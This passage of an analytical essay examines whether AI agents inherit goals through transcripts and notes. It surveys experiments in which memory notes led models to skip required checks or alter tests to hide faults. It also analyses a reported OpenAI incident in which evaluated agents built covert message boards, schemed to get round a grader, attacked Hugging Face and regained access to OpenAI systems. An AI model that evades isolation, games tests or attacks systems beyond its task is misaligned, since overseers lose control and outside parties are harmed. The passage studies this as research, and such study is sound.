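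This can also happen without inheritance. In a run with no takeover, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two poor performers as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them, citing the lack of an explicit order to sell.

In the goal-reversal experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps and then continued from its own transcript, in which the researchers had edited the standing prompt to make it look as if it had asked for low emissions from the start. A model counted as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal over the next ten steps was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Its mandate until then had been profit,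 but the instruction that explained its trades was gone, so it drew a false conclusion about its own past from an accurate record of those trades.

Obeying the standing prompt over a user and resisting an inherited record seem to be largely separate abilities. To test whether resistance to drift comes from a general habit of ranking the standing prompt above other text, the researchers followed a standing prompt about profit with a user message that asked for low emissions, and counted the runs whose average drift stayed below 0.2. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it drifted easily after takeovers. The Gemini models did very badly, although they had adapted well to the edited prompt.

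Agents also inherited less drift in a second setting, where they ordered an emergency-room queue. They were told to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need. The drift score was the share of possible misorderings that the queue contained, and each experiment had five seeds. Only Qwen3-235B kept a noticeable amount of drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, which partly clears a bad ordering, whereas a stock stays in the portfolio until someone sells it.

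### Imitation, inertia and adopted ends

A model that takes over a portfolio of low-emission stocks might keep it because it is imitating the trades in the transcript, because nothing prompts it to sell (inertia), or because it has adopted low emissions as an end. Only the third of these would be goal continuity.

The trades after the 32-step phase look like inertia, because an agent that had come to want low emissions would have spent the new money on lowering them too. The researchers fairly count the unsold stocks as drift, since the standing prompt told the agents to reallocate everything, but an agent can fail to carry out its current goal without having inherited another.

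The drift score doesn't show this difference. Suppose an agent inherits $100 million of low-emission stocks, puts $10 million of new money into profitable stocks every quarter, and never sells anything. If prices don't change, its drift after ten quarters is 0.5. An agent that deliberately splits its whole budget between the two goals also scores 0.5. Arike and colleagues had measured wrong purchases and failures to sell separately, and generally found more drift from failures to sell.

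Qwen3-235B provides better evidence of an adopted end. In one takeover it noted that emissions were already below the target, then proposed to keep reducing them by buying whichever available stock had the lowest emissions. The list of stocks changes each quarter, so the agent was applying an aim to new options rather than only repeating a purchase. However, finding the lowest number in a list is easy, and the transcript contained dozens of examples of it. The standing prompt made cutting emissions a step that ended when the firm met its target, but the agent continued past that point, so this looks like a means that has turned into an end, as "use method B" did.

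The inherited direction prevailed even though the standing prompt explicitly asked for profit. In the pressure experiment, this also depended on the takeover, because Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had stayed on course in their own runs. The takeover's role is less clear in the goal-switching experiment, where Qwen3-235B also drifted without one. Even in the pressure experiment, the takeover changed several things at once. The new model received a portfolio as well as a transcript, clients kept sending the same complaints, and the simulation sends praise to agents that drift, so the transcript would have included praise for the wrong strategy. A cleaner test would give one model the portfolio without the transcript and another the transcript with the portfolio converted to cash. Using several drifted runs would also help, since one unusual transcript could have affected every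 model in the pressure experiment.

A lineage usually passes on much less than this. A three-line note has no long series of trades to imitate, but it may contain an explicit goal, which a transcript of trades may lack. Results from transcripts could therefore overestimate or underestimate what notes transmit.

### When the record is only a note

In the most direct comparison, a short note often had a larger effect than a raw transcript. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) had models do low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. Each model then wrote a note about the user. A fresh instance faced a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, with the note, the raw transcript of the chore or no memory. The note and the transcript appeared under the same heading, which presented them as the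 instance's own saved memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in under 1 per cent of runs without memory, about a third with the transcript and about 80 per cent with its own note. The gap between notes and transcripts was wider when the memory came from ten sessions of correctly updating out-of-date software tests. Agents were then given a correct test and a faulty program. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 82 per cent of runs with notes, 1 per cent with transcripts and 3 per cent with neither.

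The writer saw only what is in the transcript, so extra information can't explain why the note has a greater effect. Part of the explanation is that notes leave out conditions. For example, a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" became "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". But notes that graders rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest notes. Perhaps models treat a rule stated in a note as more binding than an episode in a transcript from which they could infer the same rule.

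The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 acted without checking in about 15 per cent of runs with either kind of record, and Claude Fable 5 in about 5 per cent with notes. But newer models are not always safer. On a benchmark that agents can pass only by cheating, notes about repairing tests raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent but barely changed Fable 5's. No one seems to have published a repeat of the takeover experiment on models this recent, and these results give little basis for predicting its outcome.

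In a version of the experiment that involved something more like a goal, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". Depending on the Claude model, 77 to 99 per cent of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 limited it to the current task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped necessary checks in 51 to 72 per cent of later tasks. This isn't quite goal continuity, because the first instance had no lasting goal of speed to pass on. It hurried through one task because a user asked it to, and created the standing goal only when it wrote the note.

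The researchers also did not test whether a later instance would find new ways to be fast. The altered software tests offer slightly better evidence of whether agents find new means to a goal. In about a fifth of the cases where agents hid a fault, they changed the test's input so that the fault never showed, instead of rewriting the expected answer as they had learned to do. They may have found a new way to reach the goal of a passing test, or they may have read "update the test" loosely.

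#### Changing one sentence at a time

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on particular sentences in the summary it inherits. An agent works until compaction, and its successor receives only the standing prompt and the summary, not the user's request. Chu then restores the environment to the moment of compaction and reruns the successor with one or more sentences of the summary replaced by neutral filler. In a control run, Chu replaces other sentences instead.

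In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the summary still treated it as valid. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs with the original summary, in none with the false approval removed, and in all four with the control edit. Across two sets of such cases, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7, while the control edit resulted in 25. Successors that had the full history never made the mistake. Chu pooled these sets after seeing the results, and the drop in a later set was smaller, from 17 of 48 runs to 11.

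Invented restrictions had a different effect. Some summaries claimed that an action needed approval when it didn't, and the agents that inherited them often asked for permission. In the main planned test, removing the claim reduced requests only from 126 of 148 runs to 119. A second test found a larger drop, but it depended heavily on a few cases. In many of these runs, the first agent had asked to act on the wrong target and been refused. Its successor still didn't know the right target, which is probably why it asked. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including the allowed target, most of the requests stopped. So an agent that seems to be following an inherited rule may only be missing a piece of information.

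The models were small, and the experiment involved a permission rather than a goal. The study of misaligned notes by Das and colleagues came closer to testing goals, but it too did not test whether a model would look for new ways to achieve them.

#### Recording, knowing and wanting

A model may write something down without later acting on it. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users mentioned in passing that they were anxious about something such as numbers or forms, and 78 to 100 per cent of each model's notes recorded it. Only DeepSeek clearly left more important information out of later answers when given these notes than when given notes from the same chat without the remark. Gemini's omissions rose after any earlier chat, with or without the remark, so a comparison with an empty memory would have exaggerated the remark's influence.

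In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents kept to a restriction every time they received it directly, but in only 66 per cent of cases when the hand-over put a plan or deadline before it. A note that opens with "finish the move by Friday" may therefore make an agent less likely to keep to the restrictions that follow.

The clearest measurements of what notes transmit are about knowledge. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After all eight rounds, the series of agents had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

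This loss came from compressing the record, mostly from doing so repeatedly, and none of it came from replacing the agent. When each new player received the full record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent. When the writer of each note could consult the full record instead of just the previous note, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games with the largest losses.

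Liu's agents did not know at the start what counted as winning, so a good note included the goal. This is still information continuity, because each agent was already trying to make progress, which it could see on the screen, and the note helped it do so. Replacing the agent did not lower the score, but this doesn't show that the chain was one agent, because several agents working in turn can do as well as a single one.

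### The missing experiment

Each of these studies shows that a record changes what a later instance does, but none isolates motive, because imitation, obedience or a new belief could explain most of the changes. A better experiment would use a note to pass on a goal that the model would not adopt by itself, with no user repeating it, and then make the original method of pursuing that goal fail.

In the database example, Monday's instance could leave the note "I want the new database to take up as little space as possible, because the disk is small. I am compressing the images." The only task in the standing prompt is the move. The experimenter then makes three changes, and the explanations predict different responses to them.

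| Change | Imitation | Inertia | Adopted end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images arrive | Compresses them | Stores them as they are | Compresses them |
| The compression tool breaks | Retries it or gives up | Does nothing about space | Finds another way, such as removing duplicate files |
| The company installs a huge disk | Goes on compressing | Leaves old files compressed | Stops, since space no longer matters |

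The second and third changes are the most informative, because an instance must use the plan's purpose to respond well. The experimenter could also make saving space slow down the main task, to see how much delay the instance will accept.

A comparison note would supply the same facts without stating a goal, such as "The disk is small. An earlier run compressed the images." A third group would get no note but a direct instruction to save space. Let p be the share of runs in which the instance finds another way after the tool breaks. One could then measure how much of a direct instruction's effect the stated goal has:

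$$T = \frac{p_{\text{goal note}} - p_{\text{fact note}}}{p_{\text{instruction}} - p_{\text{fact note}}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the shares were 50 per cent with the goal note, 20 with the fact note and 80 with the instruction. T would then be 30/60, or 0.5. With ten runs per group, as in the takeover experiment, a difference of 5 successes against 2 could easily be chance. A difference of 50 against 20 in a hundred runs per group would be unlikely to be chance, which gives a rough idea of the scale required.

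Even if T is 1, the agent could be obeying the note. Researchers could run the two-note, two-reader test from the discussion of motivation to measure how much the result depends on the model. They could also have a manager order the agent to ignore old notes, to see how much the result depends on authority.

The experimenter should also vary whom the model takes to be the author of the notes it reads. Products differ in this, as *FOCUS* and *RECAP* do. The prompt of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, describes the summary as the work of "another language model". An Anthropic prompt in the compaction study by Wang and colleagues has the model write a summary "so you can continue to make progress". No study described here gives the same model identical notes, once as its own and once as another model's.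 In *The Memory Trap*, each model reads only notes it wrote itself.

The text must be identical under both labels so that only the label can make a difference. A difference would show that instances are more inclined to take up goals they believe are their own, but not that the goals really were their own.

An experiment can change an agent's record of the past while holding everything else fixed. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stops an agent at a decision and compares its next action under the full history, an updated summary and other versions of the past. The researchers say they could not fully separate the effects of missing information, a distorted account of progress and poor use of the information that remained. A study of motive would face the same problem, but it would allow far more control than anyone has over notes that agents leave one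 another in ordinary use, such as those of OpenAI's agents.

### Tests of persisting identity

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes a test of whether an AI system remains the same individual over time. It lists five requirements: memory that places facts in time, persistent goals, self-correction, a stable style and set of opinions, and a stable role. The proposal is conceptual and has no procedure, pass mark or results.

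It is the only one of these tests with a separate requirement about goals. A system must keep its declared objectives across sessions until it completes or explicitly revises them, and it must record any revision. An agent that silently dropped method B would fail. The requirement also puts accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user. An agent that spent years flattering its user would fail even though its goal had persisted, so the test partly measures whether an agent's goals are good. The test doesn't cover where a goal comes from, so a system could pass because a standing prompt repeated the goal every morning.

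*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two imaginary software engineers, both called Mara, who have the same public profile but different pasts. Only one of them has lived in Kyoto. An agent playing either Mara should know what happened to her and should not claim experiences that only the other had.

An agent that has only the shared profile can't do this reliably. If someone asks where Mara drank the best tea in Kyoto, the agent has the same information whichever Mara it is supposed to be. Suppose its answer fits the first Mara with probability p. No answer fits both, so its answer fits the second with probability at most 1 − p, and its average success across the two is at most one half. With m possible histories, the limit is 1/m.

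A small pilot by He and Yu tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on two pairs of histories with 22 questions, ten of which had different correct answers for the two histories in a pair. Given only the profile, both models scored 0 per cent on those ten, mostly because their answers fitted neither history. Given the recorded history in some form, they scored between 87.5 and 100 per cent. A full benchmark of about 10,000 questions is only planned.

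The test measures how faithfully an agent keeps to a recorded history. Besides recalling events, the agent must admit what it doesn't know, respect the order of events and keep confidences. But a careful actor who had studied Mara's file could pass, and so could the auditor who reads the three notes about the database and has no wish to move any tables.

The third example is soul.py, a working open-source system described in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026; not the Menon of the drift study). It keeps an agent's personality and values in one file and a log of its conversations in another. Four more files, for things such as learned procedures and relationships, have only been proposed, and there has been no controlled evaluation. Menon claims only functional identity, meaning consistent behaviour, values and knowledge. He defines an agent as continuous if the probabilities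 of its responses to the same inputs stay almost the same over time.

This definition measures similarity, so it can't distinguish one lasting agent from two separate agents that are alike. Two instances with the same weights and the same personality file would count as continuous even if neither had read anything the other wrote. An agent that changed its plans because of something it learned might not count. The personality file also acts as a standing prompt, so an agent running on soul.py could keep its values for years without its memory contributing anything. An experimenter could test this by erasing the conversation log, keeping the personality file, and checking whether the agent still pursued the same goals.

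## What was observed when OpenAI's agents inherited one another's notes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left notes for one another during a test of hacking ability that was not designed to study memory. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged messages while trying to cheat, and many attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. According to the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

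Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning before they acted. They counted each run as one agent. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than most context windows hold, so many of these agents were probably already chains of several instances.

### A newcomer takes over the research

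On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself and asked for the first agent's full notes, offering credit and collaboration. The first agent reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and projects.

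The newcomer concluded from the file that its "predecessor" had already checked one part of the system and that it didn't need to do so itself. The word "predecessor" comes from METR's paraphrase, because OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. The newcomer continued the research, set up new projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

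The new agent had the same task as its predecessor, so it had the same goal before it read the notes. Its pursuit of that goal, including the new ways it found to achieve it, can therefore look like goal continuity even if the notes passed on only information. Without the notes, it would have lost hours of research, but it would probably still have tried to pass. The hand-over is therefore only weak support for Mallen's prediction that goals will spread through memory.

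The agents also passed on a mistake in their notes. Within hours of the first message, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They didn't rely on it, because the paper describing the test had led them to believe that a grader would check how they got their answers. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check. The first agent told the newcomer about the supposed check, and most of the group's work over the next two days went into getting round it. The false belief redirected hundreds of agents without giving them a new goal, much as the discovery about "test" rows redirected the database agents. The newcomer might have reached the same belief alone, though, since its instructions also warned that other methods would fail.

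The newcomer also did not take up everything its predecessor was doing. METR traces the search for a way into Hugging Face to the first agent, which raised the idea with the others at about the time of the hand-over. Another agent took up the search the next day, while the newcomer seems to have given it little priority. Once the attack was under way, the newcomer sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. They found none, and the newcomer appeared to give up the attack, although its run ended soon afterwards and it may just have used up its budget. If it gave up because the agents found no connection, it was treating the attack as a means to an end.

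Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the newcomer "the new boss" and describes the first agent as handing over when its budget was running down. But the first agent kept running for a while, and later tested a method developed from one of the newcomer's projects. The two worked at the same time with different information, so they were two agents. The newcomer had also chosen a name to distinguish itself from the first.

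The first agent was in much the same position as Parfit's dying traveller, whose Replica will finish his book. But the Replica has the traveller's intention because the machine copied him, whereas the new agent got its aim from a second copy of the task.

### Why other agents joined the attack

METR had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the peak hour on 11 July. An agent could have several tags.

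| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check these tags carefully. If the tags are roughly right, nearly every agent wanted to pass its own test, and the messages mainly gave it a promising way to do so.

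OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) supports this reading. Only 22 per cent of the tasks in the test were ones that no model had ever solved, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents apparently came to the board because they were stuck. This makes the board's influence hard to measure, because METR analysed only agents that had used it. A fair comparison would need agents that were equally stuck but never found the board.

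Agents that read about the attack did not all respond the same way. One saw signs of it, judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model, so these two probably had the same weights as well as similar tasks. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined.

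The agent that continued because its peers were doing so may have taken their behaviour as permission. In that case the board removed a reason to hold back, without giving the agent a new goal or method. Messages could also give an agent a reason to hold back. One agent, considering emailing a researcher for access to some data, asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as improper, and the first did not send it.

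### Whether helping the group was a new end

If the messages gave agents any new goal, it was probably the group's success. Helping each other was not part of the task, yet some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing.

One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its commitment because the result could save "hundreds". The first agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget but "continuity and fairness says go", and decided to keep its promise. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. The agent's reasoning resembles the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman expects of planners, though another agent had to remind it of the plan.

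The volunteer also had little to lose, because it believed it had already disqualified itself by seeing an answer. Another volunteer in the same position reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." At least one agent, the one that first proposed one kind of risky experiment, put passing its own test first. It cancelled its own version minutes before the experiment finished, because it thought the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit.

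Training may explain why the agents helped one another. OpenAI says that it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. A model already disposed to help other agents can start doing so once it learns they exist, without acquiring a new goal. OpenAI also says that messages caused models "to deviate from their goal", which could mean either that they acquired a new goal or that they pursued the original one by forbidden means.

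Written reports led the group to resume a project that had lapsed. The first experiments on how the scoring worked had mostly stopped by the afternoon of 9 July. The newcomer read the early reports, decided the work was a priority, and assigned other agents to continue it and recruit volunteers. On 11 July one of the volunteers got a partial result. The reports preserved the project while few agents were working on it, but reading them led the newcomer to restart the work because it already wanted to know how the scoring worked, whereas an auditor could have read the same reports without restarting anything.

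### Erased messages and a different model

The wider events at OpenAI happened to include two changes that an experimenter might make on purpose. In one case the messages disappeared while the model stayed the same, and in the other a different model read what remained of the text.

Agents had built an earlier message board in May, during training. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents found a new way to leave messages for one another on the replacement system. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been in training while the first board existed.

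Training connected the two groups even though no text did. When agents earned reward by leaving messages in May, training changed the model's weights and made it more likely to leave messages in July. The practice could therefore continue after every note about it was gone. But the situation may have mattered more than the training. The agent that started the main board in July thought of it after many hours on an impossible task, when it noticed signs of other agents at work. Another capable model might have had the same idea in that situation.

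The second change came on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain access to part of OpenAI's systems. METR also mentions a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. The text left behind let later agents, including some on another model, use methods that earlier ones had worked out. The later agents had tasks of their own, so they may not have needed an inherited goal to find the files useful.

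OpenAI also describes how such boards began in training. Agents wrote notes in shared storage, often as external memory for their own use. Other agents came across the notes, inferred that they were not alone and sometimes began to use the storage to collaborate. So the same note could be a reminder to its writer and a message to another agent, and its wording did not determine which purpose it served.

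### Messages an agent did not remember sending

The agents' computers sometimes reset. METR explains that a reset also returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Agents seem to have started saving copies of their notes on the board for this reason. After one reset, an agent saw messages that it recognised as its own but did not remember sending.

On Locke's theory, this agent did not send them. Yet it had much more in common with the sender than Wednesday's instance has with Monday's. Sender and reader shared the same context up to the point the reset restored, and by the earlier argument about full logs, the reader could recompute nearly all the internal states that went with it. The reader continued from that point rather than from where the sender stopped, so the two were separate continuations of the same earlier work, and the sender's ended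 before the reader's began.

If a woman sends some messages in the evening and a blow to the head then erases all her memory of that evening, most people would still say that she sent them, because the same living body was there throughout. The agent has no comparable link to the hours it lost. Its weights were the same before and after, but over a thousand other agents on the board had those weights too.

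The agents also had practical trouble with identity. One admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name, which triggered an unwanted action. On 13 July some agents started to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows that the sender holds a certain key. If an agent kept its key in its notes, any later instance that read them could sign as the same agent. That would be enough to decide whose instructions to follow, but would not show that the two instances were the same agent in any deeper sense.

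### Limits of the evidence

Most of the agents ran on one model and had similar tasks, so agreement between them is weak evidence that one influenced another. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone, and suggests that they shared a background as instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. A message might therefore prompt a thought that its reader was already close to having.

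The agents also ran at the same time, so they could answer each other's questions, hand out work and press each other to keep promises. An instance can do none of this after its run has ended. Some of the effects may therefore depend on live conversation and be weak evidence about notes left by an earlier run. The later agents that used leftover files are closer to the database case, but the public reports describe them in much less detail.

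GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, since nobody could read that many transcripts in six days. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warns that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. It could also have mistaken an agent's stated reason for its real one. The hand-over itself is more certain than the counts of motives, because METR's report quotes the messages and some of the reasoning behind them.

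### Civilizations or writing things down

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) presents the events as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations". The first lasted from May until early July, when OpenAI erased its messages. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI's own systems from 13 July. Patel compares the first agent and the newcomer to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and says the third civilization inherited the second's research.

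Calling each group a "civilization" obscures a difference between the two successions. The second group used the same model as the first, but the first group's messages had disappeared. Text survived from the second group to the third, but on Patel's account the third used a newer model. Only the third group continued an earlier one if continuity depends on notes, and only the second did if it depends on weights.

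Some readers objected that Patel had written about the agents too much as if they were people. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". An interpretationist would agree, and the agents' reasoning gives plenty of grounds for attributing aims to them. But this doesn't show that they got those aims from each other, since a thousand agents that each want to pass a similar test will behave much as if they had agreed on a common purpose.

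Ben Thompson (2026), on his site Stratechery, thinks the models were only writing things down. He says they always work this way, because producing each new token takes a fresh run over everything written so far. He concludes that models are not persistent entities. He also sees no evidence that agents have volition or intrinsic motivation, and says OpenAI gave them their goal.

METR's findings mostly support Thompson about the goal, since nearly all of the 100 agents were looking for a way to pass. But he also says that OpenAI didn't tell them what not to do, whereas METR says the instructions made clear that they should use only the intended method. The agents pursued a passing score by methods the task ruled out, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. Their shared goal was therefore not quite the one OpenAI had set, though it probably came from training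 and the task rather than from the notes.

Thompson's argument about tokens is too broad. If a fresh run for every token means that nothing persists, then no agent lasts long enough to finish a sentence, and there is no way to distinguish an agent that continues its own work from a new one that takes over another's. Thompson also describes coding agents' notes as a crude form of memory, and after denying that the agents were a civilization, he adds that writing things down may be what civilization is. He and Patel agree that text let agents build on each other's work, but disagree about whether to describe that work in terms of motives.

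### A personal task list

Thompson also briefly describes agents he uses himself. He had started more software projects than he could keep track of, so he created an agent to record what he was working on, what was waiting for him and what he wanted to do next. When the list became unwieldy, the agent made a status board. He then set up a similar agent for an assistant who helps run his house, and the assistant added reminders, a daily briefing and a way of stepping through projects. Thompson calls the system transformational but gives no measurements.

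Here the goals belong mainly to the people. Thompson wants his applications finished whether or not an agent has written that down, and if he lost the list, he could dictate much of it again. Years earlier, he had hired someone to manage his tasks in an ordinary program he never opens, and nobody would say those tasks became that person's own ambitions. An agent that reads the list each morning could keep a project going for months with the sole aim of helping whoever owns the list.

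When Thompson rebuilt the system, he moved some parts, including the reminders, into ordinary code that follows fixed rules. These reminders can arrive on the right day even if no instance has worked on the project since someone set them.
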